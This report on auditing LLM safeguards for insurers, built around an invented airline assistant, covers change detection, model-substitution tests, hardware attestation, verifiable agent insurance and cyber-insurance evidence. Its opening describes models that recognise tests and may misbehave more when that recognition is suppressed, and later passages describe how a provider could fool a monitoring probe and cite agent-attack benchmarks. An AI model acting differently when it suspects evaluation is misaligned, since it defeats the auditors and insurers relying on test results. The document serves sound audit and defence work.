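The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. When Anthropic adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress its signs of recognising a test, the model became more likely to misbehave in some cases. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues added or removed remarks about testing in the reasoning of several openly available models and found at most small effects on their answers. At least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an assessment because the model it was testing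 seemed to recognise the test, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

Most of this research is about whether models misbehave of their own accord, but the airline is more worried about customers tricking its assistant. Still, a model that recognises a tester might refuse a request it would grant to a convincing customer.

An outsider can measure whether an obvious test changes the results by sending the same 200 hostile requests twice to a copy of the assistant, first from an account called "Test User" with an empty booking history, then from accounts with realistic names, trips and earlier conversations. If 4 requests succeed the first time and 14 the second, the obvious test understated the success rate, at 2% instead of 7%. If the results match, the model may have treated both sets as real or both as tests.

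*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes that auditors narrow their claims to what the test can support. For the airline, an auditor would replace "the assistant is secure against manipulation" with "the assistant resisted these 200 requests in a test it may have recognised". Claims about the payment ceiling need no such qualification, because the model takes no part in enforcing it.

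## Checking that the system tested is the system in use

An auditor who reports that the assistant resisted 200 hostile requests is describing the assistant on the day of the test. Suppose an outsider tests the invented airline's assistant in March, and an underwriter relies on the result for a year. Any of these changes could make the result out of date:

| What changes | At the invented airline | Where to look for a record |
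|---|---|---|
| The model | The provider adjusts the model behind the same name | Model version in each log entry, provider's notices |
| The standing instructions | An engineer adds a line about being generous after delays | Saved versions of the instructions |
| The documents | The airline rewrites its hotel policy | Saved versions of each page |
| The filter | An engineer switches it off on a busy day and forgets to switch it back on | Dated filter settings |

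Providers have many reasons to change a model they already serve. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, list new hardware or software, fixes for newly discovered attacks, and cheaper versions that store the model's numbers less precisely. They also describe three incidents in 2025, two blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update, in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with altered standing instructions. A test run the week before any of these changes would not have detected it.

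### The test of seven chatbots on voting questions

The system tested can also differ from the one in use from the start, if the tester reaches the model by a different route from its users. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had a firm put common voter questions to seven AI products. Gardner (2026), the nonprofit's founder, reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics in October were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. One in three of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, as were one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

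Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface (API), according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). An API lets other companies' software use the model. A provider's own app can add instructions, search and filters that a developer using the API has to set up separately. The nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web interface.

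Anthropic's objection is reasonable, and asking the same questions by both routes is the right way to test it, but too few questions could miss a real difference. With 100 answers by each route, error rates of 33% and 25% could easily differ by chance, so the results could seem "comparable" even if a safeguard prevented a quarter of the errors. Meta made a similar objection in 2024 to a test described in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, in which Meta's Llama 2 model wrongly answered that Californians could vote by text message.

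Claude was also changing at the time. On 14 October, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) described stronger election safeguards. The next day, The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reported that Claude would start using a nonprofit's database of official voting information. Claude's answers from early October might therefore differ from what voters saw on election day.

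The right way to test the airline's system is through the chat window its customers use. Questions sent to the model provider's developer interface would test the model without the airline's instructions, policy pages or filter.

### Pinned versions and change records

The simplest way to prevent unannounced changes is to use a pinned version, which is a model name with a date or number, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. The provider promises not to change the model behind a pinned name, whereas an unpinned name may start pointing to a new model without notice. The outsider can read the name in the airline's settings and check it against the log.

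On the day of the test, the outsider can compute a hash of each part that the airline controls: the standing instructions, the filter settings, the tool permissions and every policy page. Months later, the outsider can compute the hashes again and see which parts have changed. An engineer could hand over the old files instead of the ones in use, so the outsider should also take the instructions from a few recent log entries. If the log contains 14 versions of the instructions since March and the change record lists 11, somebody has made three changes without recording them.

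Not every change needs a full retest. A corrected baggage fee might need five test questions, but a new model version or tool could affect almost anything the assistant does.

This takes the outsider a few hours, but it still relies on the provider's word that the pinned model hasn't changed. The airline's files would look the same if the provider changed the model without changing its name.

### Asking the same 500 questions again

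The outsider can ask the assistant the same 500 questions every month and check whether the answers change. This can reveal changes to the system that nobody recorded, including any the provider made.

Suppose the airline's assistant answers 97% of the questions correctly in March and 93% in April, or 485 and then 465. If nothing had changed, the best estimate of its true rate would be the average, 95%. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between two such scores typically varies by chance, would be:

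√(2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 500) ≈ 0.0138

The fall of 0.04 is about 2.9 times the standard error. Chance alone would produce a difference that large, in either direction, about once in 270 comparisons.

That calculation treats the two months as if they used different questions. Since the questions are the same, a better test counts only those whose result changed. Suppose 26 answers went from right to wrong and 6 went from wrong to right, a net loss of 20. If the system had not changed, each of those 32 answers would have been equally likely to go either way, and the chance of at least 26 going the same way would be about 1 in 1,900. Even in the least clear case, with 35 answers getting worse and 15 getting better, the chance of a split at least that uneven would be about 1 in 150.

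If the questions represent the 50,000 policy answers the assistant gives each month, the number of wrong answers has risen from 1,500 to 3,500 a month. A smaller fall, from 97% to 95%, would mean 1,000 more wrong answers a month but would be harder to detect, because by the first calculation chance would produce a difference that large about one time in nine.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If each test has a one in 20 chance of a false alarm, an outsider who tests weekly has about a 93% chance of at least one in a year, assuming the weeks are independent. A stricter threshold that lowers the chance per test to one in 1,000 cuts the yearly chance to about 5%, but it also misses more real changes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead combines evidence from repeated tests in a way that lets the tester check at any time and stop when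 the evidence is strong enough.

A few practical problems can make the comparison misleading:

- **The questions don't stay hidden.** The airline's log contains them after the first run, so an engineer could find them and correct only those answers. The outsider should send them from ordinary customer accounts and keep a second set in reserve. If the score on the first set stays at 97% and the second set scores 90%, somebody may have tuned the assistant to the test.
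- **The right answers change.** When the airline raises its surfboard fee, the outsider has to update the answer key, or a correct answer will count as an error.
- **The grader can change too.** If an LLM marks the answers, its provider may have updated it since March. The outsider should have it mark the March answers again and see whether they still score 97%.

Policy questions won't show that a filter is off, because good answers contain nothing for it to block. The test set also needs cases for each of the other safeguards, such as a prewritten harmful reply for the filter and a customer request that should be passed to a person.

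If the score falls, the outsider can look for the cause by restoring the March instructions, documents and model version one at a time in a copy of the system. This is much easier if the airline has kept them.

### Statistical tests for a changed or substituted model

Chauvin and colleagues developed a much cheaper way to monitor only the model. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The researchers send the letter "x", ask for one token, and record these logarithms.

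The numbers vary slightly even when the model has not changed, partly because the provider processes many customers' requests together. The researchers therefore average each token's numbers over a batch of requests and measure the gap between these averages and those from an earlier batch. They then mix the two batches and split them at random many times. If random splits rarely produce a gap that large, the service has probably changed.

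The new test was evaluated on 290 altered versions of five small models. Its score was higher for a changed model than for an unchanged one about 91% of the time, compared with 88% for a test using algebra questions and 67% for one comparing written answers. At GPT-4.1 prices, running the new test every hour for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for the written answers.

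The researchers also monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. The average rate was 0.86 per endpoint per year, but it differed a lot between providers, and they found no changes in a combined 6.9 years of monitoring OpenAI endpoints. They had no confirmed list of changes to check their results against, and some of the 37 may have been new hardware or software. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

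The method works only where the provider returns these numbers. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, 23% of the reachable endpoints did. A provider could also recognise the letter "x" and answer it with the old model. *Behavioral Fingerprints* describes an alternative called B3IT that needs only the text of the replies. It uses prompts for which the top two or more tokens are almost equally likely, so a small change in the model can alter which one it outputs.

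A change test can't show whether the provider was serving the advertised model in the first place. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could charge for one model but answer with another, such as a smaller one from the same family. This substitution is especially hard to detect when it affects only some requests.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, test for this by running the advertised model on their own computer and measuring how surprising each returned answer would be if that model had written it:

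*z* = (*actual surprise* − *expected surprise*) / *standard deviation*

Honest providers use different settings, which can make all the answers somewhat more or less surprising. The test first adjusts for temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choices are, until the scores centre on zero. It then flags the endpoint if more answers still have a *z* above 3 than an honest provider would normally produce. The limit was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200, depending on the model and the type of request.

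This table gives the results when a provider secretly answered 10% of requests for the model Qwen3.8-27B with something else. The tester sent 200 ordinary requests.

| What answered instead | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model in the same family | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 69% |
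| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% |

The last two rows are the same model by name, so whether the test works can depend on how a company hosts the model. Doubling the number of requests raised the 69% to 93% but left the 0% unchanged. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in provider charges and used two to eight minutes of time on a specialised processor.

The test's false alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each of 26 honest endpoints, excluding ten others with unusual settings. One of those ten adds its own instructions to every request, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. The provider had disclosed the instructions, but an auditor of a deployed assistant would want to know about them.

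The airline could not use this test if it rents a model with secret weights from OpenAI or Anthropic. The test is more useful to a deployer that pays an outside host to run an openly available model, where the host can save money by substituting a cheaper one.

### Telemetry shared by model providers

A model provider knows when it changes a model, so it could tell the insurer through the telemetry partnerships that Trout and colleagues recommend. They cite an estimate that three providers account for over 80% of deployments, so a few agreements could cover most of the market.

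Besides the filter setting, the data feed could include the model version and a hash of the standing instructions. A change in the hash would show that the instructions had changed without revealing what they say. If the airline's feed showed a new model version, the underwriter could ask for the 500 questions to be rerun the next day.

If one bad update affected hundreds of policyholders on the same day, telemetry would show which ones. But the provider reports this data itself, and it would have little reason to disclose that it had substituted a cheaper model.

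### Hardware attestation

With hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement of which software is running, so the outsider doesn't have to take the company's word for it. The airline could use it for the server that holds its filter and refund code. The steps are roughly these:

1. When the server starts, the chip computes a hash of the software it loads.
2. The outsider sends the server a random number.
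3. The chip signs a statement containing the hash and the random number, using a secret key protected inside the chip.
4. The outsider checks the signature with the chip manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with that of the software tested in March.

The random number stops the airline from sending an old statement. Comparing hashes has no statistical error rate like those of the model tests.

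The statement covers only what the chip measured. If the software loads its filter threshold or policy pages after starting up, an engineer could change those without affecting the hash, unless the software measures them too. The airline could also run the approved software on one server and send the app's customers to another. Tying the encryption of each conversation to the approved server would prevent this. Because the airline rents its model, the provider would have to attest the model separately.

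An attested audit applies the same idea to the test. The questions, the grader and the model run together on a protected server, and the chip signs a statement linking the score to the hashes of all three. This can be done without showing the questions to the airline or the model to the outsider. The score still has sampling error, and the outsider still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the protection around the server.

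Cryptographic proofs need no special chip to show which model produced an answer, but they are slow. According to Chauvin and colleagues, zkLLM, a 2024 system, takes several minutes to prove one result from a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. At three minutes each, proving all of the airline's 500,000 monthly requests would keep about 35 machines busy around the clock. Proving 300 requests chosen at random after they were answered would take 15 hours and, by the rule of three, could show that the provider had substituted another model in at most about 1% of requests. TOPLOC, a faster method from 2025, compares compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations but, like zkLLM, needs the provider's cooperation.

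### Verifiable agent insurance

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a scheme that focuses on proving what an agent did and automatically pays the customer if the agent broke a rule. The company that operates the agent makes specific promises and sets money aside to back them. This works more like a deposit than an insurance policy, because the money comes from the company itself and no insurer shares the loss.

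The airline might promise that its assistant will never refund more than $200 without staff approval, and offer $100 to any customer who proves that it did. It would put perhaps $5,000 into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out under fixed rules. The contract would also store a hash of the promise, so the airline couldn't quietly rewrite it.

During each conversation, software logs every tool call and approval. After each entry, it sends the customer a signed hash of the record so far, and it regularly posts hashes to the blockchain. A customer who suspects a violation files a claim with a small bond, which she loses if the claim fails. The airline then has three days to give the full record to an independent verifier. The verifier checks it against the hashes, applies the rule and reports the verdict to the contract. If the airline's record is missing or doesn't match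 the hashes, the customer wins.

The proof is therefore meant for the verifier, who sees the whole record. The customer and the public see only hashes and the outcome. The proof shows that the recorded actions broke a particular rule, but it does not identify the model or show whether the filter was on.

Hua and colleagues built a working version and tested its rules on three sets of simulated agent tasks:

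| Tasks | Violations detected | With extra records | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on agents (AgentDojo) | 399 of 427 (93%) | Not tested | 16 of 194 |
| Airline and retail customer service (τ³-bench) | 49 of 274 (18%) | 164 of 274 (60%) | 1 of 53 |
| Office work (ClawsBench) | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 51, or 5 with extra records |
| All | 451 of 709 (63.6%) | 566 of 709 (79.8%) | 6.7%, or 7.4% with extra records |

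The overall figures are too optimistic for an airline because they depend heavily on the attack tasks, where the researchers could write rules for attacks they already knew about. One rule banned messages containing a specific phishing link, which a real company would not know in advance. In customer service, fewer than one violation in five was detectable from the original records, because customers often gave permission in ordinary conversation, which the rules could not check. Detection rose to 60% when the agent had to ask for permission through a tool that recorded the answer.

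These rates also depend on how the researchers identified violations. For the customer-service and office tasks, they took a majority vote of three LLMs on each run. The result matched the human reviewers' judgment on 27 of 30 customer-service runs and 24 of 30 office runs.

Recording took less than 80 milliseconds per tool call. Blockchain fees were about half a cent or less per session, so the airline would pay up to about $500 a month in fees for its 100,000 conversations.

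The design still requires trusting the airline to connect unmodified recording software to every tool. Attestation could show that the approved recording software was running, but not that every refund passed through it. The verifier must also be honest and prompt, unless the parties replace its judgement with cryptographic proofs.

The deposit is another weak point. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that a company could deliberately break its own promise in conversations with itself and claim the money before real customers do. Customers can look up the balance before they start, but the money could be gone by the time they file a claim. Fifty successful claims of $100 would empty the airline's deposit, and later customers would have to wait for the airline to refill it.

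## Whether cyber insurers' security requirements reduced losses

Even if an outsider confirms that the invented airline's filter, refund ceiling and log exist, cover the whole system and work, an underwriter still has to decide how much to reduce the premium. That depends on how many claims such safeguards prevent. The nearest precedent is cyber insurance. Cyber insurers have asked about security controls for many years, tightened their requirements after the ransomware losses of 2019 to 2021, and know which policyholders later made claims.

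It is often said that those requirements improved security and brought losses down. That statement contains three separate claims:

1. Companies that have a control claim less often than companies that don't.
2. Insurers' requirements led companies to adopt controls they would otherwise have done without.
3. The requirements themselves lowered losses.

The third can be false even if the first two are true. Suppose 1,000 companies with MFA make 20 claims a year, and 1,000 companies without it make 40. An insurer then requires MFA of all of them, and they all comply. If the first group made fewer claims only because it had more competent IT staff, the second group will still make 40 claims a year.

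### Companies with a control claim less often

Most of the research tests the first claim. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, gathered 18 studies, eleven from industry and seven from universities. Each study had to compare the security controls of real organisations facing real attackers with an outcome that mattered to those organisations, such as an insurance claim. Both authors have worked for the cyber insurer Coalition, which produced some of the data.

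The 18 studies contained 128 usable results but measured such different things that Woods and Seymour mostly ignored effect sizes and compared how controls ranked within each study. Reducing the attack surface, meaning the parts of a company's systems that an attacker can reach, ranked first, and installing security fixes quickly ranked second. Coalition, for example, found that policyholders with one unfixed critical flaw were 33% more likely to make a claim.

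The best-known figures come from *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, published in 2023 by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan. The broker matched its clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their cyber claims. The last column below converts the figures into percentages.

| Control | Times less likely to claim | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening (enforcing secure settings on every system) | 5.58 | 82% |
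| Privileged access management (limiting who has administrator powers) | 2.92 | 66% |
| Endpoint detection and response, or EDR (software that watches each computer for attacks) | 2.23 | 55% |
| Logging and monitoring | 2.19 | 54% |
| Fixing serious flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 54% |
| Security training | 1.76 | 43% |
| Email filtering | 1.56 | 36% |
| MFA | 1.44 | 31% |

Companies that implement one of these controls well tend to implement the others well too, so Marsh's figure for each control partly reflects other things the company does. If the eight effects were real and separate, a company with all the controls would be about 690 times less likely to claim than a company with none, which is implausible. Woods and Seymour make the same criticism. Because Marsh tested the controls one at a time, its results are open to confounding, where some other factor, such as a good IT department,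 explains both the control and the low number of claims.

A company's size may matter more than any security control. In one of the 18 studies, the number of internet addresses and domains that a web-hosting company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network. Dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that revenue was the most important predictor of claims.

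### The MFA puzzle

MFA comes last in Marsh's table, but Microsoft found that it reduced the risk of compromise by 99% for accounts on its Azure Active Directory service. A Google study found that MFA tied to a device prevented 94% of attacks that began with phishing (messages that trick people into giving up a password) and 76% of targeted attacks.

The results differ partly because Microsoft counted compromised accounts, whereas Marsh counted insurance claims, many of which don't start with a stolen password. Suppose a third of claims do, and MFA prevents 99% of those and none of the rest. Claims would then fall by 33%, and a company without MFA would be about 1.5 times as likely to claim as one with it. That is close to Marsh's 1.44, so both findings could be right.

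Woods and Seymour suggest that MFA is also less effective when a company rolls it out unevenly, since an attacker may need only one old account without it. Marsh McLennan reports that MFA worked only where it covered all remote logins, all administrator accounts, and all critical and sensitive data. But the 1.44 figure already comes from companies that said they had such broad coverage, so uneven roll-out can explain the low figure only if some of them were wrong. That is easy to believe, because the companies assessed themselves.

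Confounding probably makes MFA look more effective than it is. The security firms Arete and Cyentia found that 69% of ransomware victims with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. MFA doesn't restore locked files, so the companies that had it were probably better prepared in other ways. If the same is true of Marsh's clients, 1.44 is too high an estimate of MFA's own effect. But the companies that criminals most want to attack also have the most reason to install MFA, which biases the estimate in the other direction.

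The attackers may also differ. Marsh has many large clients, which attract criminals with the resources to get around MFA, for instance by taking over an employee's phone number. Most attacks on ordinary email accounts are much cruder. Microsoft and Google were also evaluating their own products, so they had little reason to publish a disappointing result.

Marsh's later *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) examined how thoroughly companies had installed their controls. Each 25% increase in EDR deployment across laptops and workstations was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. If that held at every level of coverage, extending EDR from a quarter of a company's computers to all of them would lower its likelihood of a breach by about 27% (1 − 0.9³). Phishing-resistant MFA was associated with a 9% lower likelihood of a breach than other MFA.

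These results fit Woods and Seymour's main conclusion that how a company implements a control matters more than whether it has one. Woods and Seymour also predict that rules requiring particular controls are unlikely to reduce risk. That seems too strong, because a rule can specify how the company must implement the control. For example, requiring MFA on every remote login is much better than just requiring MFA.

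The 2025 report also found that companies that regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to suffer a serious incident. Marsh credits the rehearsals with encouraging better habits, which may be right. But a rehearsal does not itself stop a break-in, so the result looks like more evidence that well-run companies follow many good practices, including rehearsals.

### A survey that tried to separate cause from effect

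Attacks can also lead companies to improve their security, which makes controls look useless or even harmful in a simple comparison. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) matched 102 US organisations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 others of similar size in the same industries. Its data on attacks came from a list kept by Temple University, and its data on security products came from a commercial database of companies' technology.

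In 2018, both groups had products covering an average of about 1.5 of five basic security functions, such as protecting systems and recovering after an attack. By 2022, the average was 2.4 for the attacked group and 1.9 for the others. A comparison using only the 2022 data would have shown that the attacked organisations had broader protection on average.

In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues tried to solve this problem with an instrumental variable. The method requires a factor that leads a company to adopt more controls but is otherwise unrelated to whether it is attacked. If companies with more of that factor suffer fewer attacks, the controls must be the reason.

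The data came from a survey of Israeli businesses in 2020 and 2021, run by the Central Bureau of Statistics and the National Cyber Directorate. The sample was the 993 companies that knew about security guidance the directorate had issued in 2017. The instrumental variable was whether a company said it had fully implemented that guidance.

The 384 companies that had done so used 15.8 of the survey's 20 controls on average, and 42% of them had handled an attack in the past year. The other 609 used 14.7 controls, and 49% had handled an attack. The simplest version of the method divides one difference by the other:

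(42% − 49%) / (15.8 − 14.7) ≈ −6 percentage points per control

Gandal and colleagues used an instrumental variable and adjusted for size, industry and internet use. They estimated that each extra security control lowered the chance of an attack by 4.7 percentage points. Without the instrument, they estimated from the same data that each extra control raised the chance by 2.3 points.

They also estimated the combined effect of six basic controls, including a strong password policy, two-factor authentication and up-to-date software. For the most exposed companies, which were large and used both cloud services and online sales, having all six cut the estimated chance of an attack from 80% to 42%. This 38-point fall is very uncertain. The 95% interval runs from a fall of about 81 points to a rise of about 5, and the *p*-value is 0.09, above the conventional limit of 0.05.

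The choice of instrument is a bigger worry than the width of the interval, because nobody randomly assigned companies to follow the guidance. Gandal and colleagues treat full implementation as a sign of vigilance, and they argue that vigilance affects attacks only by leading a company to adopt more controls. But a vigilant company may also run the same controls more carefully, and the estimated effect of adding controls would then include the effect of that care. They acknowledge a different flaw, that some companies may have followed the guidance because of an earlier attack, and expect it to make their estimate too small.

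The survey also counted attempted attacks that a company had to deal with. Only about one in ten companies that reported an attack said it did any harm, too few to analyse. So although the survey is the best evidence that controls prevent attacks, it doesn't show how much they save an insurer.

### What insurers can see from outside

Cyber insurers can scan the systems an applicant exposes to the internet for open ports, outdated software and known flaws, so they don't have to rely on what the applicant tells them. They can do this without the applicant's help and repeat it during the policy year.

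*Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) describes how insurers use such data. The report comes from the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies. Coalition, an insurer, runs decoy systems to see which flaws criminals are exploiting, then warns policyholders who have those flaws. The warnings are worth sending because 45% of Coalition's ransomware claims in 2024 began with access through a virtual private network (VPN), which staff use to connect remotely, and another 18% began through remote desktop software.

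Scans have also produced the most specific findings. Coalition found that companies with exposed devices from the VPN supplier Fortinet were three times as likely to file a claim. At-Bay, another insurer, found claim frequencies of 0.19% for companies that ran Microsoft Exchange, 0.14% for those on Microsoft's cloud email and 0.07% for those on Google's. Insurers can act on these figures, but they don't prove that switching from Exchange to Google would prevent claims, because companies that run their own email servers may be older or larger.

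Woods and Seymour warn of a "searchlight effect", in which researchers study whatever is easy to measure. An outside scan can cover thousands of companies, so there are many results on open network ports and outdated software. Controls inside a company are harder to study without its cooperation. Privileged access management came second in Marsh's ranking, for example, but only two of the 18 studies looked at controls of this kind. A lack of evidence for a control may therefore mean only that few people have studied it. Woods and Seymour add that scan findings are still useful because attackers see the same outside view.

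Even insurers may not make full use of the security information they have. In an account included in Pain and Romanosky, Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen describes his study of data from one of the largest US insurance brokers. In 2021 and 2022, applicants' own answers helped to predict who obtained cover, but scores from outside scans did not. The scores also had no meaningful effect on small companies' premiums. This may be partly because only large insurers have access to the scores, and because scoring companies sometimes revise them after an incident. Insurers limited their losses mainly by capping how much they would pay.

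### Whether the requirements changed what companies did

As ransomware losses grew, insurers raised their prices and narrowed their cover. *Ahead of the Breach* (Oyima-Antseleve, 2023) cites 2021 figures showing that 74% of organisations faced higher premiums and 43% had to bear more of each loss themselves. Insurers also became stricter about security. *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims* (Recamara) reports that by 2025 the market widely regarded endpoint detection and response (EDR) and multi-factor authentication (MFA) as essential for obtaining cover.

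Companies say they responded to insurers' requirements. Pain and Romanosky cite a survey by Delinea in which about 96% of companies bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them for cover. In another survey, by Sophos, 76% had spent more on security to apply for cover. More than 70% of respondents to a survey commissioned by At-Bay had increased their security spending in the past year.

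All three sponsors sell either security products or insurance. The surveys also lack a comparison with similar companies that faced no requirement, and security spending was rising anyway. In the study by Hajizada and colleagues, organisations that had not disclosed an attack went from an average of 2.5 security products in 2018 to 5.1 in 2022. A change in how the database classified products may account for some of that increase, but an insurer that compared only its policyholders' security in those two years might have attributed all of it to its own requirements.

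Later changes are just as hard to attribute. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that since 2023 the focus has moved from whether a company has the basic controls to how well it uses them. Insurers' demands and the general fear of ransomware are both likely reasons.

Refusing coverage gives companies a stronger incentive to adopt a control than offering a discount does. Allianz turned down an airport partly because it had no MFA for remote access, which gives an applicant like that a clear reason to install MFA. A discount is often less than the control costs. Pain and Romanosky give the example of a company that could save $10,000 on its policy by investing $100,000 in security. The second claim is therefore probably true for the few controls that insurers insist on, and less likely to be true for the rest. None of these figures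 shows how many companies would have adopted the controls anyway.

### What happens after a company buys insurance

Requirements could also fail because the insurance itself makes companies careless. *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services*, a theoretical paper, models a company that can buy cover and finds that insurance usually reduces its effort to prevent breaches but increases its effort to limit the damage afterwards.

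Oyima-Antseleve concludes that some companies use insurance as a substitute for defence. The study used security scores from the rating firm SecurityScorecard for large and medium-sized US listed companies from October 2022 to October 2023. Insured companies had about 2.6 times the odds of a breach that uninsured companies had.

The evidence for substitution is weak, though. Oyima-Antseleve inferred which companies had insurance from the wording of their annual reports, for example by counting a company as insured if a cybersecurity term appeared within ten words of "insurance". Companies rarely publish their security budgets, so the study used general overheads and research spending instead. Neither differed significantly between insured and uninsured companies. A simpler explanation for the higher breach rate is that companies that expect trouble buy insurance. In the broker's data, Ning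 found that riskier companies were more likely to buy cover, but their risk did not increase afterwards.

Marsh's *MythBusters*, a 2026 study with the University of St. Gallen, used more than ten years of data on clients with revenue under $1 billion to track ransomware attacks before and after companies bought cyber insurance. It compared buyers with companies that never bought insurance but whose risk had followed a similar path. The study found no evidence that buying insurance increased the risk of an attack.

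Marsh is a broker, and this result is reassuring for its customers, but it does not support the idea that insurers' requirements reduce attacks. If companies had to improve their security to qualify for insurance, and the improvements worked, buyers should have suffered fewer ransomware attacks than comparable companies. Marsh reports no such reduction, either before or after they bought it.

The study doesn't show that the requirements failed. Many of the purchases may have come before insurers became strict, and a modest fall in attacks could be too small to detect in these data. The study also measured how often attacks happened, so it would miss any benefit from controls that reduce the loss from an attack, such as good backups. Marsh plans to study severity next.

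### Why lower losses do not prove that the requirements worked

Insurers often judge their results by the loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums. For US cyber policies sold on their own, it was roughly two-thirds in 2020 and 2021 and fell to about 45% in 2022. Insurers had tightened their requirements shortly before the fall, which may have contributed to it, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

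Higher prices could explain the fall in the loss ratio without any improvement in security. Suppose an insurer collects $100 million in premiums and pays $66 million in claims, a loss ratio of 66%. If it raises prices by half and pays the same claims, the ratio falls to 66/150, or 44%. US cyber prices rose by more than half between early 2021 and the end of 2022. Falling prices now have the opposite effect. US premiums grew by nearly 11% in 2025 while the number of policies grew by about 34%, according to the rating agency Fitch in *Cyber-Insurance Growth Brings Rising Underwriting Risks* (2026). The average premium per policy therefore fell by about 17%, partly because of lower prices and perhaps partly because more small companies bought cover. A higher loss ratio in 2026 would not prove that security had become worse.

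Claim frequency is a better measure because prices don't affect it directly, but it depends on whom the insurer accepts. When Allianz turned down the airport, it avoided any claims the airport might have made. If the airport then went uninsured and didn't improve its security, Allianz's results would improve while the total damage from cybercrime stayed the same.

Requirements can also shift attacks to other targets. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that when one company strengthens its security, criminals may find others more attractive. An insurer would then see fewer claims from its policyholders, while others would suffer the losses.

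Criminals have also changed their methods. In Claims Journal (2026), a specialist named Hewerdine describes smaller groups that try to extort companies without the tools for a full ransomware attack. The resulting figures can be confusing. Risk & Insurance's *Ransom Payments Drop 44% Even as Cyber Claims Surge, Cowbell Reports* (2026) describes falling ransom payments but rising claims, so whether the problem seems to be shrinking depends on which figure an underwriter uses.

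Victims have also become less willing to pay ransoms. According to Coalition, about 80% of clients of Coveware, a ransomware negotiation firm, paid in the early years of the ransomware wave, but that share later fell to a record low of 31%. Not all of those clients were insured, so insurers' requirements can't be the whole explanation.

The latest reports do not establish whether the requirements reduced losses. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) describes the frequency of incidents as stable in several countries in 2025 and credits better detection and resilience. It also puts the average cost of a US data breach at over $10.2 million, the highest on record. Controls might be preventing cheap incidents but not expensive ones, or lawsuits might have become more costly.

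A randomised trial could separate these explanations by requiring a control from some randomly chosen policyholders and not from others. None of the 18 studies in the review was a randomised trial, and neither were the later ones by Marsh, Hajizada and Oyima-Antseleve. There also doesn't appear to be a natural experiment, in which an outside event imposed the requirements on one group of companies but not another. The closest study is *The supply of cyber risk insurance* (Eling, Kartasheva and Ning, 2024), which used a 2017 change in US tax rules on reinsurance to study how much cover insurers supply, rather than whether their security requirements reduce losses.

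Insurers could create such an experiment from their own records. Suppose an insurer begins to require MFA at every renewal from 1 January. A company that renews that day has to comply eleven months before one that renews on 1 December, and renewal dates probably have little to do with how careful a company is. If 2% of companies would normally claim during those months, and the requirement cut that to 1.5%, the insurer would need about 11,000 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Large insurers could pool their data to reach that number. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) notes that insurers are among the few organisations able to see how controls affect outcomes, because they handle the claims.

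So the third claim is unproven. The requirements probably prevented some losses, since fixing known flaws and locking down remote access makes technical sense, but nobody has measured the reduction. An underwriter who cut a premium by 31% for MFA because of Marsh's table would be treating a correlation as a measured effect.

### What carries over to LLM safeguards

The cyber evidence supports checking what a safeguard covers and how well it works, as well as whether it exists. If an insurer asks the invented airline only "Do you filter replies?", the airline could answer yes even if the filter misses the phone app, just as a company could answer yes about MFA after leaving it off its administrator accounts.

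Confounding will also be a problem for LLM safeguards. Airlines that test their filters every month will probably also keep better policy pages and employ more staff to take difficult cases, so the first claims data will make each safeguard look more effective than it is. Multiplying these apparent effects together would be as misleading as it was for Marsh's eight controls.

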